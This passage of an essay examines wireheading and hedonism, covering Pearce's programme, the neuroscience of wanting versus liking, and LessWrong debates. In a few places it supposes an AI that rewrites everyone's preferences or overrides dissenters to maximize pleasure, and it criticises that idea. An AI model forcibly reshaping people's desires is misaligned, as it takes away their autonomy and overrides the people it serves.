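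The evidence from drugs is less encouraging. Gómez-Emilsson notes that people on methamphetamine, which also raises dopamine, often repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. Pearce's own account of mania includes racing thoughts, reckless spending and sometimes rage. More dopamine can evidently increase drive, but neither writer had an example of a treatment that permanently increases it in healthy people without narrowing or disordering their interests.

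Another objection is that a life without pain would be shallow. Bastian (2018), in *The Other Side of Happiness*, introduces Pearce's programme after observing that people who pursue pleasure and avoid pain seldom ask what complete success would mean. A successor manifesto, HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, answers that people tend to approve of whatever they are used to. Those who live with chronic pain find meaning in it, and humanity may likewise have persuaded itself to value suffering that it could not escape. This may well explain some of the resistance, but like denisbider's "cached emotions", it would explain away good objections as easily as bad ones. The 2026 manifesto's stronger reply is that nobody needs to settle whether melancholy has value before treating severe depression and chronic pain.

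Grief is a harder case. Suppose the violinist's sister dies and her mood falls from +85 to +70. This is a catastrophe by her standards, and she will miss her sister and think about her constantly. But she will never feel worse than pleasant, and even at the funeral she will feel ecstatic by present standards. The shifted scale preserves grief's effect on her behaviour, but someone who thinks a death ought to hurt cares about the feeling itself. An abolitionist could point out that naturally cheerful widows suffer less than others, and that nobody concludes they loved their husbands less. That comparison makes milder grief acceptable, but it is doubtful whether it also covers grief with no pain at all. People who accept the rest of the programme might reasonably want an exception for grief.

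### Who would choose the set point?

One objection on HedWeb is that Pearce cannot both abolish suffering and leave people free, since somebody will always choose to be miserable. He replied in *Objections* that he advocated abolishing only involuntary suffering. He predicted that voluntary suffering would also disappear because people would give it up, just as hardly anyone today refuses an anaesthetic before surgery.

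He admitted that adults overrule toddlers and pets for their own good, and that a superintelligent being might regard us as no more competent than toddlers. He still rejected compulsion, partly because he thought even a hint of it would frighten people and turn them against the whole project, so a utilitarian who wants to end suffering should never propose it.

This is a sound reason for a government or a political movement, but a weak restraint on a friendly AI that cares only about total happiness. The AI in *Welcome to Heaven* could rewrite everyone's preferences before their fear could spread or hinder anything. Anyone who wants protection from such an AI needs an objection to force that does not depend on the side effects of using it.

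Children cannot choose their own set points, so Pearce expected parents to choose for them. He argued in *Objections* that even ambitious parents would avoid genes for depression, because miserable children compete badly, and that most parents would at first want fairly happy children rather than sublimely happy ones. The 2026 manifesto answers the objection that a child has not consented by saying that no child consents to the genes it would otherwise get. This is a fair reply about consent, but it does not show that parents will choose well. Pearce mentioned that joyful children are more rewarding to raise, but the temperament that suits a parent may not be the one the child would later have wanted.

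Pearce conceded on HedWeb that some suffering will persist as long as some parents conceive in the ordinary way. Ending all of it would require every one of these parents to change their mind or somebody to stop them, and no political programme has ever achieved unanimous agreement.

### Rotating between kinds of bliss

Pearce usually distinguished his programme from wireheading. Gómez-Emilsson, who works at the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, kept the term and asked how to wirehead well. He divided pleasure into fast, slow and spiritual euphoria. Fast euphoria comes from stimulants, exercise or the expectation of something wonderful, and slow euphoria comes from opioids or a hug. Spiritual euphoria comes from a changed sense of the big picture, through meditation, philosophy or psychedelic drugs.

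The brain normally resists the fast and slow kinds of euphoria by weakening the effect of each successive use and by producing the opposite feeling when use stops. Too much stimulation leads to a long, low-level depression, and too much calm leads to anxiety. Drug addicts are in this sense failed wireheads. Electrodes seem to avoid both effects, he wrote, but a person who can have unlimited amounts of one euphoria may lose interest in everything else.

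Gómez-Emilsson proposed rewiring the feedback so that each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens the response to itself and makes another kind easier to reach. His imaginary wireheads, Link and Leona, wake up full of zest and work hard. In the afternoon their fast euphoria gives way to the spiritual kind, and they explore strange states of mind. By night they are ready for slow euphoria, which prepares them for the next morning's zest.

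To see why they would keep moving, suppose a fresh euphoria is worth 90 points and loses 5 points for every hour of use, while the next one climbs from 70 to 90 over the first four hours. After two hours both are worth 80, and from then on Link does better by switching. He never feels worse than +70, but he always has a reason to do something else eventually.

This design is more specific than Pearce's, but it solves a different problem. The violinist's mood changes because of her sister, whereas Link's would change on schedule even if nothing happened to him. Scheduled mood changes keep a person from getting stuck, but she learns nothing about the world from them. Gómez-Emilsson partly recognized this, since he also required his wireheads to have an accurate picture of their surroundings and to produce information that other people would pay for.

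He thought blissful people would need the income because he feared that those who spent their resources on bliss would lose to "pure replicators", minds that do not care how they or anyone else feels and devote everything to surviving and copying themselves. His remedy was an economy in which people discover new states of consciousness and sell the instructions for reaching them. This would work only while enough buyers still cared about feeling good.

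Gómez-Emilsson based his interest in transitions between moods on his analysis of a social network where hundreds of thousands of people recorded their moods, choosing from 176 words. Hope and relief often came between depressed moods and happy ones, and people who felt "blessed" or "loved" tended to stay happy for longer than the general pattern predicted. The results show that some moods lead to others more often than they would by chance, but not that anyone could rearrange the sequence, and he expected a genetic method to require billions of dollars of research.

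### How far the biology has come

Research on happiness supports a set point, but not the strict version Pearce relied on. Econlib (2010) summarizes an article in *American Psychologist* that found five weaknesses in the hedonic treadmill theory. Set points differ between people and are not emotionally neutral, some people adapt to events much less than others, and a set point can change. Pearce was therefore too pessimistic about what better circumstances can do. The article also found that pleasant emotions, unpleasant emotions and life satisfaction can move in different directions. If so, raising someone's pleasure would not necessarily remove her suffering, which is what an abolitionist cares about most.

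People also start from a higher point than the violinist did. The psychologist Robert Cummins placed set points between 71 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, according to reductholism, in *the hedonic treadmill and set point*, with each person moving within a band 18 to 20 points wide. (The resemblance to the shifted scale above is a coincidence, as his scale measures ordinary people.)

According to the 2026 manifesto, genes account for about 40 to 50% of the differences in well-being between people, and thousands of variants each contribute a little. The common variants that researchers can now measure account for only 5 to 10%. Heritability describes why people differ at present, so these figures don't show how happy a redesigned human could be, but they do give an idea of what parents could achieve soon by choosing among embryos.

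Suppose a couple tests ten embryos with a genetic score that captures the full 10%. The score's variance among siblings is only about half that in the population, so the best of the ten would exceed the average by about 1.54 × √(0.10 ÷ 2), or 0.34 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is 5 points on the violinist's original scale, the child gains less than 2 points, while Pearce's shift requires 80. Real scores predict less than the ideal one assumed here, so the actual gain would be smaller.

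A few people with rare mutations offer more direct evidence. In 2019 researchers at University College London and their colleagues described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who had needed almost no pain relief after a normally painful hand operation and had the lowest possible scores on tests of anxiety and depression. She lacked part of a gene called FAAH-OUT. In 2023 the London group showed that this deletion makes a neighbouring gene, FAAH, less active. The enzyme made from FAAH breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance produced by the body. Cameron had worked and raised a family, so a person can live a full life with very little pain or anxiety.

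Her case supports the abolition of suffering better than it supports gradients of bliss. She had often burned or cut herself without feeling it, and she reported being forgetful. Pearce wanted milder signals to replace pain as a warning, but she lacked much of that warning. She is only one person, and her low anxiety score doesn't measure joy. Copying the effect with a drug has proved difficult. In a trial published in 2012, a Pfizer drug that blocks the FAAH enzyme raised anandamide in people with arthritic knees but relieved their pain no better than a placebo.

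HedWeb's 2026 manifesto concedes that the genetics of suffering is much more complicated than it seemed in 1995, and that a gene variant that predisposes people to depression may also have benefits. It predicts that gene therapy to adjust mood in adults will not arrive until some time between 2040 and 2080, with patients at high genetic risk of mood disorders treated first and healthy people later.

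## Does electrical stimulation of the brain produce pleasure or only craving?

In arguing for constant bliss and defending the electrode, respectively, denisbider and Pearce both assume that direct stimulation of the brain feels wonderful. Scott Alexander questioned this assumption in *Are wireheads happy?*. Animals and people with electrodes in the brain's reward centres go to great lengths to get more current, but they would do so even if the current made them crave more without giving them pleasure.

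Neuroscientists call the pull toward a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of receiving it "liking". Alexander had also noticed a difference between the two in himself. Pringles were far from his favourite food, but eating one made him badly want another, though he liked the taste no more than before. He loved every second of writing a novel but never got past the second chapter, because he could not make himself sit down and start. He warned that someone who paid a black-market surgeon for an electrode might be desperate to keep it running without being happy at all.

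He took his neuroscience mainly from a newspaper article and the website wireheading.com. The original experiments support his main point well, but they don't support some of his details.

### How hard rats work for current

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered rewarding brain stimulation by accident at McGill University. Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds had little experience of brain surgery, and that the first electrode he implanted missed the midbrain and landed much further forward. Olds put the rat on a table and switched on the current when it was in a particular corner. The rat kept going back to that corner, and when Olds stimulated it in another spot, it came to prefer that one.

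Olds and Milner then tested rats in a box with a lever. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes their published test. For three hours every press sent current into the rat's brain, and for the next half hour the lever did nothing. The researchers counted the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. They pressed in 75 to 92% of the intervals while the current was on, but in only 6 to 21% after it was turned off. At some other sites the current made no difference, and at a few the rats tried hard to avoid it.

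*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported that rats with electrodes at the best sites pressed a pedal up to 7,000 times an hour for current. A rat whose pedal did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was in front of the box's only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, receiving over 50,000 shocks, then slept and started again at the same rate.

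Not every site had this effect. One rat with a septal electrode pressed the pedal 1,000 times an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had access all day. Olds thought that rats with electrodes towards the front of the brain could get enough stimulation, while those with electrodes in the hypothalamus apparently could not.

To test whether the pressing was just a compulsion that developed in a small box, he made rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run each day, before they had received any current that day, took over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. They had evidently remembered the current overnight and wanted it. He also made rats cross a floor that gave them increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats endured more pain to reach the current than rats that had not eaten for a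 day endured to reach food.

*Wireheading* (Taylor, 2012), a student essay on whether electrodes could become a consumer product, repeats the famous claim that rats will press a lever for brain stimulation until they starve. It cites a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, in which rats had access to food for only a short time each day and could also press for stimulation during that time. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the time pressing and starved. This shows that those rats chose stimulation over food when they had little time for either, but not that they would ignore food that was always available.

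An animal's willingness to work for brain stimulation does not measure how much it enjoys the stimulation. According to Norgren, psychologists in the 1950s thought it did, because they treated reinforcement as another word for reward and took reward to mean pleasure.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either, said that both were worthless, and often insisted that they were choosing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. If people can work for a drug without enjoying it or even noticing it, a rat's lever pressing cannot show that the rat feels pleasure.

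There is also a little evidence for pleasure in animals. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs stimulated more than 400 sites in the brains of waking cats and found three, all in the posterior lateral hypothalamus, where the current made them purr. Olds later found that rats worked hardest for current in the same area. Purring is only weak evidence because cats also purr when they are hurt.

### What Robert Heath's patients said

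Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, put electrodes into the brains of people, who, unlike rats, could describe what they felt. He operated on 26 severely mentally ill patients between 1950 and 1952, according to Taylor, whose account comes from a 1986 book by Judith Hooper and Dick Teresi.

Some patients reported pleasure. When Heath stimulated the septal area of a severely depressed woman, she asked what he was doing and told him, "You must be hitting some goody place". Stimulation there also relieved pain in people with cancer and arthritis. Another patient received the chemical messenger acetylcholine through a tube into the septal area and reported intense pleasure, including orgasms that lasted half an hour.

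Other reports fit Alexander's suspicion better. In 1963 Heath described two men who carried stimulators with buttons for different parts of the brain. One of them, who had narcolepsy, liked the septal button best. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one, and he sometimes pushed the button frantically to try to get there. The other man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him feel he was about to remember something. He kept pressing it to bring the memory into focus, even though another button felt better, so the number of presses alone would have been a misleading measure of his pleasure.

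Heath told Hooper and Teresi that people who are feeling good don't stimulate themselves constantly, and Pearce later wrote much the same. A commenter on Sotala's post remembered an even more reassuring experiment, in which volunteers carried a stimulator for about a week and all but one used it no more than ten times a day. When asked for a reference, the commenter could find only the interview with Heath. Heath's patients were not healthy volunteers, so nobody knows how a contented person would use a stimulator.

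Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man who had often been in hospital with suicidal depression (Mind Hacks, *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, 2008). Heath and Charles Moan wrote in 1972 that B-19 stimulated himself until he felt an almost overwhelming euphoria, and that he protested vigorously when they disconnected him. Taylor mentions a depressed man, probably B-19, who pressed 1,500 times an hour, but Heath reported that B-19 pressed 900 to 1,500 times in three-hour sessions, or 300 to 500 times an hour.

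Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has questioned whether even this electrode was pleasant. He noted that the published reports never quote B-19 as saying it felt nice. The current made B-19 want to masturbate and want more current, but did not bring him to orgasm. Berridge may be right, but he is relying on other people's decades-old descriptions, while Heath and Moan observed the patient themselves and thought he was euphoric.

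The researchers also had reasons to see the results they hoped for. Heath wanted to find out whether pleasurable stimulation would lead B-19 to have sex with a woman, and he brought in a prostitute to test this. He counted the experiment as a success, and it has become one of the most notorious attempts to change a person's sexual orientation. B-19 reportedly consented, but a suicidal patient who depends on a hospital can't easily refuse its doctors. The psychologist Alan Baumeister reviewed the Tulane programme in 2000 and judged it unethical even by the standards of its time. The abuse also weakens the evidence, since patients under such pressure may say what their doctor hopes to hear. The evidence is weaker still because Heath did not normally compare real stimulation with a dummy button.

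### The woman who asked her family to take the dial away

A better-documented case came from the treatment of pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, which relays sensations to the rest of the brain. Soon after the operation, she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. She got the most pleasure by leaving it on at 75% of its maximum and adding short bursts at full strength, though, like Heath's patient with narcolepsy, she never reached orgasm.

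In time she was stimulating herself all day and neglecting her family and hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device, trying to make it stronger. She continued even though the current sometimes disturbed her heartbeat. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. During the last two years the researchers described, her compulsive use came with anxiety attacks, a feeling of unreality and almost complete inactivity.

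Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Taylor notes that the patient had a history of addiction, so other patients might have been able to stop. She said that the current felt good, so her case does not support the idea that electrodes cause craving instead of pleasure. It suggests that pleasure may start the habit, which can then continue even when the pleasure hardly explains its strength. It is unclear from the report how much she still enjoyed the current by the end.

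### Separating liking from wanting in the laboratory

Berridge's group used a measure of pleasure that does not depend on how hard an animal works. Researchers put a drop of liquid in a rat's mouth, so that the rat doesn't need to want it enough to go and get it, and film the rat's face. Sweet tastes make rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues, while bitter ones make them gape and shake their heads. Berridge writes "liking" in quotation marks for these reactions, to distinguish them from consciously felt pleasure.

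In the 1980s Berridge, like most of his colleagues, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. If so, removing it should have made sugar less pleasant. His group tested this with a poison that destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the parts of the brain that matter most for reward. The rats stopped eating and drinking on their own and did not pursue any other reward. But when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as before.

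The dopamine-depleted rats could still learn to dislike a sweet taste and then gaped at it, so their reactions were not just a leftover habit. A drug that does not act on dopamine also made them like a different sweet taste more than usual. The group concluded that rats need dopamine to want a reward but not to like it.

Raising dopamine in mice increased their motivation but not their pleasure. In a 2003 experiment, Susana Peciña and colleagues used mutant mice with only a tenth of the normal amount of a protein that clears dopamine away, which left them with about 70% more dopamine between their nerve cells. On a runway leading to a sweet reward, these mice left the start box sooner than normal mice, stopped less often and were harder to distract. But when they tasted sugar, their faces showed no more pleasure than those of normal mice.

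Researchers have found a similar pattern in people, who can report their own feelings. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even if they were apathetic about getting them. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a 2015 review of the loss of pleasure in psychiatric illness, concludes that changing dopamine does not reliably change liking in animals or humans. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) adds that L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, does not make ordinary people rate their feelings as more pleasant. Amphetamine also raises dopamine, and the size of the rise is a better predictor of how much more of the drug people want than of how much they like it.

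Liking depends more on the brain's own opioids and on a few small areas that Berridge calls hedonic hotspots. *Affective neuroscience of pleasure* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2008) places one in the nucleus accumbens, one in the ventral pallidum and one in the brainstem, each about a cubic millimetre in rats. When researchers inject a hotspot with a drug that activates opioid receptors, the rat may lick its lips two or three times as often at the taste of sugar. The same injection outside the hotspot, but in the same part of the nucleus accumbens, makes the rat want more food without liking it more. In one small "coldspot" there, it makes the rat like sugar less.

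Rats can even want something they have never liked. In an experiment published in 2009, Amy Tindell and colleagues taught rats that a signal meant a dose of salt water about three times as salty as seawater, which the rats found disgusting. They later depleted the rats of salt for the first time in the animals' lives and gave the signal alone. Cells in the ventral pallidum immediately fired strongly, much as they do for a signal that predicts sugar. The rats had never found the salt pleasant, so they could not have wanted it because they remembered enjoying it.

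### Does a rat's face show that it feels pleasure?

All the rat research here depends on treating the animal's facial reactions as a sign of pleasure, and Berridge and Kringelbach give several reasons for doing so. Newborn babies, orangutans and rats react similarly to sweet and bitter tastes, and the timing of the movements follows the same rule across species of different sizes, which suggests that they inherited the reactions from a common ancestor. A rat's reactions also depend on more than the taste itself, and they change when a person's enjoyment would. Rats lick their lips more at sugar when they are hungry. Rats that lack salt lick their lips at the same strong salt that normally makes them gape, and people who lack salt say that it tastes good.

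Berridge and Kringelbach also answer the worry that the drugs only make animals more active. A drug in a hotspot makes a rat lick its lips more only if the rat has something pleasant in its mouth, and it does not make the rat gape more at bitter tastes. A general increase in movement would affect both licking and gaping.

The biggest problem for this method is that some of these expressions don't require most of the brain. In experiments from the 1970s, rats with surgically disconnected forebrains still licked and gaped at tastes, as did human babies born without most of their brains. If a brainstem can produce these expressions when no one is there to enjoy the taste, they might be only reflexes. Defenders of the method reply that in an intact animal the forebrain controls these reflexes, which is why hunger and the hotspots can change them. This is a good reason to think the expressions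 track how the brain as a whole evaluates a taste, but it doesn't show that the animal feels anything.

Berridge and Kringelbach think that liking can be unconscious even in people. In an experiment they describe, volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces changed how much the volunteers wanted a drink and how highly they rated it, but the volunteers felt no change in mood. This ought to worry a hedonist, because if core liking can occur without any feeling, an AI that maximized lip-licking, or the brain activity behind it, might produce a great deal of "liking" without any happiness.

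Other researchers reject animal evidence more generally. *Our evolved unique pleasure circuit makes humans different from apes* (2018) argues that animal studies cannot replace human self-reports, and cites evidence that a dopamine system evolved differently in humans than in apes. The objection is fair against a theory of human pleasure based only on rats, but weaker against the claim that dopamine is not needed for liking, because that claim also rests on what people with Parkinson's disease reported about milkshakes.

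### What the LessWrong posts got wrong

Alexander wrote that a University of Michigan study had "knocked out" the liking and wanting systems in rats, each without affecting the other. He said the rats without liking ate exactly as much but didn't lick their lips, and their pleasure areas did not light up in an MRI scan. Rats without wanting enjoyed food when they got it but weren't especially motivated to seek it.

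His description of wanting is right but far too mild, since the rats without dopamine would have starved if nobody had fed them. His description of liking is wrong. The brain's capacity for basic pleasure is very hard to remove, and Berridge and Kringelbach know of only one hotspot, in and around the back of the ventral pallidum, whose destruction abolishes normal liking for sugar. A rat with that damage gapes at sugar as if it were bitter, rather than becoming indifferent to it.

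Alexander was probably thinking of an experiment that Kyle Smith and Berridge published in 2007. They injected an opioid drug into the hotspot in the nucleus accumbens, which made rats lick their lips more and eat more. When they also blocked opioid signals in the ventral pallidum, the extra licking disappeared but the extra eating did not. The experiment removed an artificial increase in liking but not ordinary liking. The researchers looked for signs of activity in slices of brain tissue, not in MRI scans. Alexander's argument still holds, because the rats did eat more without enjoying the food more.

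In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, Sotala wrote that people had thought lever-pressing rats were stimulating a pleasure centre, but "it later turned out" they were stimulating a centre for wanting to seek things out. He gave no source. The idea probably goes back to the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described a SEEKING system in the brain that makes animals explore. *On the physiology of jouissance* (2013), a paper that compares neuroscience with psychoanalysis, identifies this system with Berridge's wanting circuit.

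Olds's description fits Sotala's account well. After its first shock at one of the best sites, a rat sniffed in every corner of the box and quickly handled whatever lay in its path until it stepped on the pedal again. It did not settle down contentedly. The most direct later evidence comes from Berridge and Elliot Valenstein, who in 1991 stimulated the hypothalamus of rats at sites where the current made them eat eagerly. The current did not make the rats like sugar more, and if anything, they showed more signs of disgust.

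But Sotala stated this too confidently. The 1991 experiment shows that stimulation did not improve the taste of sugar, but a rat might still have enjoyed the current itself, in a way unrelated to taste and not visible in its face. Olds also found that rats stopped pressing much sooner at some sites than at others, so one explanation may not cover all sites. Many of the hardest-working rats were probably driven mainly by wanting, but no experiment has established that they felt no pleasure.

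Muehlhauser's summary in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* is more careful and gives a reference for nearly every claim. He makes one small mistake, describing the salt experiment as recording the rats' brains while they were being fed salt. The crucial recordings came before the rats tasted any, which strengthens his point because they had not yet had any pleasure from the salt. In another 2011 post, *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, he added that some experts use terms other than "liking" and "wanting", but that he had found no major expert who rejected the basic facts.

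### What researchers and patients say now

Robinson and Berridge's review in the 2025 *Annual Review of Psychology* finds that the distinction between wanting and liking has held up for more than thirty years. It also underlies a theory of addiction. In some people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more and more strongly to reminders of the drug, an effect that can last months or years after they stop. They want the drug more but like it no better, or even less. This resembles what happened to the woman with the dial, who was using current instead of a drug.

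Robinson and Berridge helped to create the distinction between wanting and liking, so they are not neutral judges of it. They acknowledge that some prominent addiction researchers still write as if a lack of dopamine dulled pleasure. At least one experiment also fits poorly with their view that dopamine produces wanting rather than pleasure. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues had 27 people listen to music after taking a placebo, a dopamine-blocking drug or L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine. The listeners reported more pleasure after L-DOPA and less after the blocking drug. Dopamine may contribute to complex pleasures such as music, which unfolds over time and depends on expectation, even if it adds nothing to the enjoyment of sugar.

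Surgeons have implanted deep brain stimulators in many thousands of people, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease, and some of these patients report pleasure. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who came to enjoy the "morphine like" sensation he got from switching his electrode off and on. A patient with pain in a missing limb found the relief from a brainstem electrode pleasurable, and Berridge and Kringelbach suggest his brain may have been releasing its own opioids. Taylor describes depressed patients who said their feelings of heaviness and emptiness disappeared as soon as their doctors turned on the current.

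Some effects of stimulation look more like wanting than pleasure. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues reported on three people with severe depression who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. The patients noticed no change in their mood when the doctors first switched on the current. But one of them remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited the cathedral, and he went there the next day. Another wanted to take up bowling again. Although the stimulation did not produce bliss, wanting to do things again was valuable for people who had lost interest in everything.

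Other patients with electrodes nearby have reported something much closer to bliss. In 2012 Matthis Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who felt intensely happy at higher settings. He later asked his doctors to turn up the current so he could feel somewhat happier than he needed to, and they refused. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, treated a woman whose depression had resisted other treatments. She laughed when they stimulated the right place, and later said she had felt intensely joyous. Her permanent device, which has no button, delivers a few seconds of current when it detects a pattern of brain activity that accompanies her symptoms.

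These patients were ill, and sudden relief from years of misery must itself feel wonderful. Their reports therefore cannot show how much pleasure the same electrode would give a healthy person, or whether the pleasure would last under constant stimulation. But they are strong evidence against the claim that electrical stimulation causes only craving.

### Could a device aim at liking?

Someone who wanted wireheading to give people pleasure would now know to avoid an electrode that acts mainly on the dopamine system. But wanting is easier to trigger than liking. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) describes wanting as the product of a large, widely distributed system, while liking comes from a smaller set of hotspots. A surgeon who misses those hotspots may therefore produce a patient who cannot stop pressing the button but gets little pleasure from it. Counting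 the presses would not reveal the mistake, and might even make the operation look successful.

The hotspots are probably large enough to target with an electrode. In Olds's rats, an electrode affected cells at least half a millimetre from its tip. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about half a cubic millimetre and would fit inside a rat's hotspot. If human hotspots are larger in proportion to the brain, each would be about a cubic centimetre. But current excites nearly every kind of cell and nerve fibre around the tip, whereas the experiments that increased liking used drugs that act on particular receptors. A device that released chemicals, like Heath's tube of acetylcholine, might therefore be a better model than Niven's wire.

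Stimulation meant to produce pleasure would probably need to act in several places at once. Smith and Berridge found that blocking one hotspot cancelled the extra liking produced by another, so pleasure seems to rise above its normal level only when the hotspots are active together. Researchers have kept finding more places involved. In 2008 Berridge and Kringelbach could not say whether any part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, causes pleasure or only registers it. In 2017 Daniel Castro and Berridge reported hotspots in two areas of the rat cortex.

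A more serious difficulty for orgasmium is that stimulating a hotspot makes sugar taste better to a rat but does not make the rat lick its lips when it has nothing to taste. If human pleasure works in the same way, a device aimed at liking would not produce bliss on its own, and its user would still need food, music or company to enjoy. The result might be closer to Pearce's higher set point than to a person lying motionless with a wire in her head. This is far from certain, because researchers have tested it mainly with tastes, and Heath's patients reported pleasure when nothing else pleasant was happening to them.

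None of these obstacles would stop a superintelligent AI that understood the brain completely. The neuroscience does not rule out Kaufman's assumption that engineers could target pleasure. Alexander's objection is a strong reason to refuse the electrodes that surgeons can implant today, and a good reason to distrust any AI that measures its success by how eagerly people seek more. The objection does not apply to denisbider's AI, which could produce liking directly, without craving.

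## Do people want anything besides reward?

Even a device that produced liking without craving would appeal only to people who want pleasure more than what they would give up for it. In June 2011, two LessWrong writers disagreed about whether people want anything besides pleasure. On 11 June, Muehlhauser argued in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* that neuroscience had confirmed that they do. A week later, a member called muflax wrote in *Why No Wireheading?* that he could not understand what it meant to value something apart from the rewarding feelings it brings.

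### From brain signals to desires

When people told Muehlhauser that everyone acts only for pleasure, he would first ask them to imagine a machine that gave them maximal pleasure for the rest of an unusually long life, while they flew through deep space where nobody could interfere. Most said they would refuse it. Because people can misjudge their own desires, he then cited experiments on wanting and liking. If extra dopamine makes people pursue a reward harder without enjoying it more, pleasure cannot be the only thing that motivates them.

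Muehlhauser also suggested that people confuse wanting with liking because the brain mixes their signals. Berridge and his colleague Wayne Aldridge had found single cells in the ventral pallidum that each carry signals for wanting, liking and learning.

But "desire" is ambiguous here, as several commenters noticed. A smoker who hates cigarettes and can't give them up wants to smoke in Berridge's sense, yet he would deny that smoking is one of his goals. The laboratory cases that separate wanting from liking are mostly similar. They show that something besides pleasure moves people, but it is often a craving they would happily lose. Muehlhauser's examples of what people want were a trip to Costa Rica, good sex and success for their loved ones. The dopamine experiments don't rule out that someone wants to see Costa Rica only because she expects to enjoy it. The evidence that people have goals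 besides pleasure that they would stand by comes from their refusal of the machine, and the neuroscience adds little to it.

One commenter thought the experiments were irrelevant to ethics, since everyone already knows that a child may want to put her hand in a fire and not like the result. He argued that only liking has value in itself, because people can want something by mistake but cannot like something by mistake. This doesn't follow, since people can't be mistaken about having a headache either, and headaches are not the only bad thing.

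### Who was making that argument?

Another commenter reconstructed the argument that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both seemed to be attacking: people desire only pleasure for its own sake, an AI should maximize whatever people desire for its own sake, and therefore an AI should maximize pleasure. The commenter agreed that this argument fails but asked, "who is making that argument?" Muehlhauser had evidently met people who made it, but the best-known hedonists in the debate did not. Toby had denied that people seek only happiness, and denisbider wanted the AI to override anyone who desired something else. Both thought pleasure was good whether or not people desired it.

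For the same reason, Muehlhauser could not infer what an AI should do from a fact about motivation alone. Another commenter said there is no easy argument from "many people value this for its own sake" to "the AI should promote it". The argument also needs a theory, such as that a person's life goes well when her desires come true. That theory is sensible, but Muehlhauser never stated or defended it.

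A different objection was that engineers could build a better machine. If a pleasure machine fails because it supplies liking but not wanting or learning, they could add the other two signals. Kaufman allowed for something similar a year later in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, writing that a device might aim at "both pleasure and desire". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks desires are only brain signals. It doesn't help with a father who wants his sick daughter to recover, because no signal in his own brain would amount to her recovery. But this is a claim about what his desire is for, and measuring his dopamine would not establish it.

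One reader asked why he should want something that didn't make him happy just because his genes made him value it, and wondered whether he should redesign himself as a hedonist. *Not maximizing your own happiness is a fallacy*, a LessWrong post from June 2025, argues that it is irrational to have any other goal than your own happiness. It changes Muehlhauser's thought experiment so that the pleasure would last forever but require the deaths of a billion innocent people, and advises accepting the offer because any guilt would disappear once the pleasure began.

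This assumes its conclusion, because only someone who already believes that happiness is all that matters for a person will agree that refusing goes against her interests. It also defends selfishness more than hedonism, since hedonistic utilitarians count the victims' happiness too. GreaterWrong lists the post's score as −39, compared with 28 for muflax's. One reader refrained from downvoting it only because the score was already negative enough, and said he would tell anyone who got such an offer to walk away, because whoever made it must be delusional or running a scam. Another doubted it would convince anybody who wasn't already maximizing their own happiness. The readers who replied objected more to the lack of an argument than to the idea that happiness is valuable, so the score is weak evidence of what LessWrong thinks of hedonism.

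### Values as predictions of reward

muflax was far more cautious. He did not endorse wireheading, and he took the disagreement of people he respected as a sign that he might have missed something. By wireheading he meant finding all the reward circuits in the brain and stimulating them directly, like "a vastly improved heroin". By reward he meant any enjoyable feeling, including excitement as well as bliss.

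He said that he predicted which actions would bring rewarding feelings, did them, and dropped any that disappointed him. If he got something he had wanted and felt nothing, he would conclude that he had predicted badly or that someone had cheated him, not that he valued the thing for its own sake. People who talked about "valuing" states of the world reminded him of someone who has a funny feeling and reports the presence of the Holy Ghost. He suspected that they were confusing their feelings about an imagined future with caring about the future itself.

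He had collected eight arguments against wireheading, which he ranked from weak to very weak, and he gave a short answer to each:

1. People do not always act to gain rewards. He answered that people are bad at predicting rewards and good at explaining away their failures.
2. People can enjoy something while wanting to stop, or carry on with something they do not enjoy. He could not remember doing either, and he suspected that such people had misjudged what would reward them.
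3. A wireheaded person would no longer be the same person. He asked what this self was and why anyone should preserve it.
4. Some people simply do not want it. He asked how they knew what they wanted.
5. Most people refuse a hypothetical offer of wireheading. He answered that the result depends on the wording, and that the community normally distrusts majority intuitions.
6. People thinking about distant events favour complicated achievements, while people thinking about the present favour simple pleasures, and the far-sighted self is the true one. He found the opposite equally plausible.
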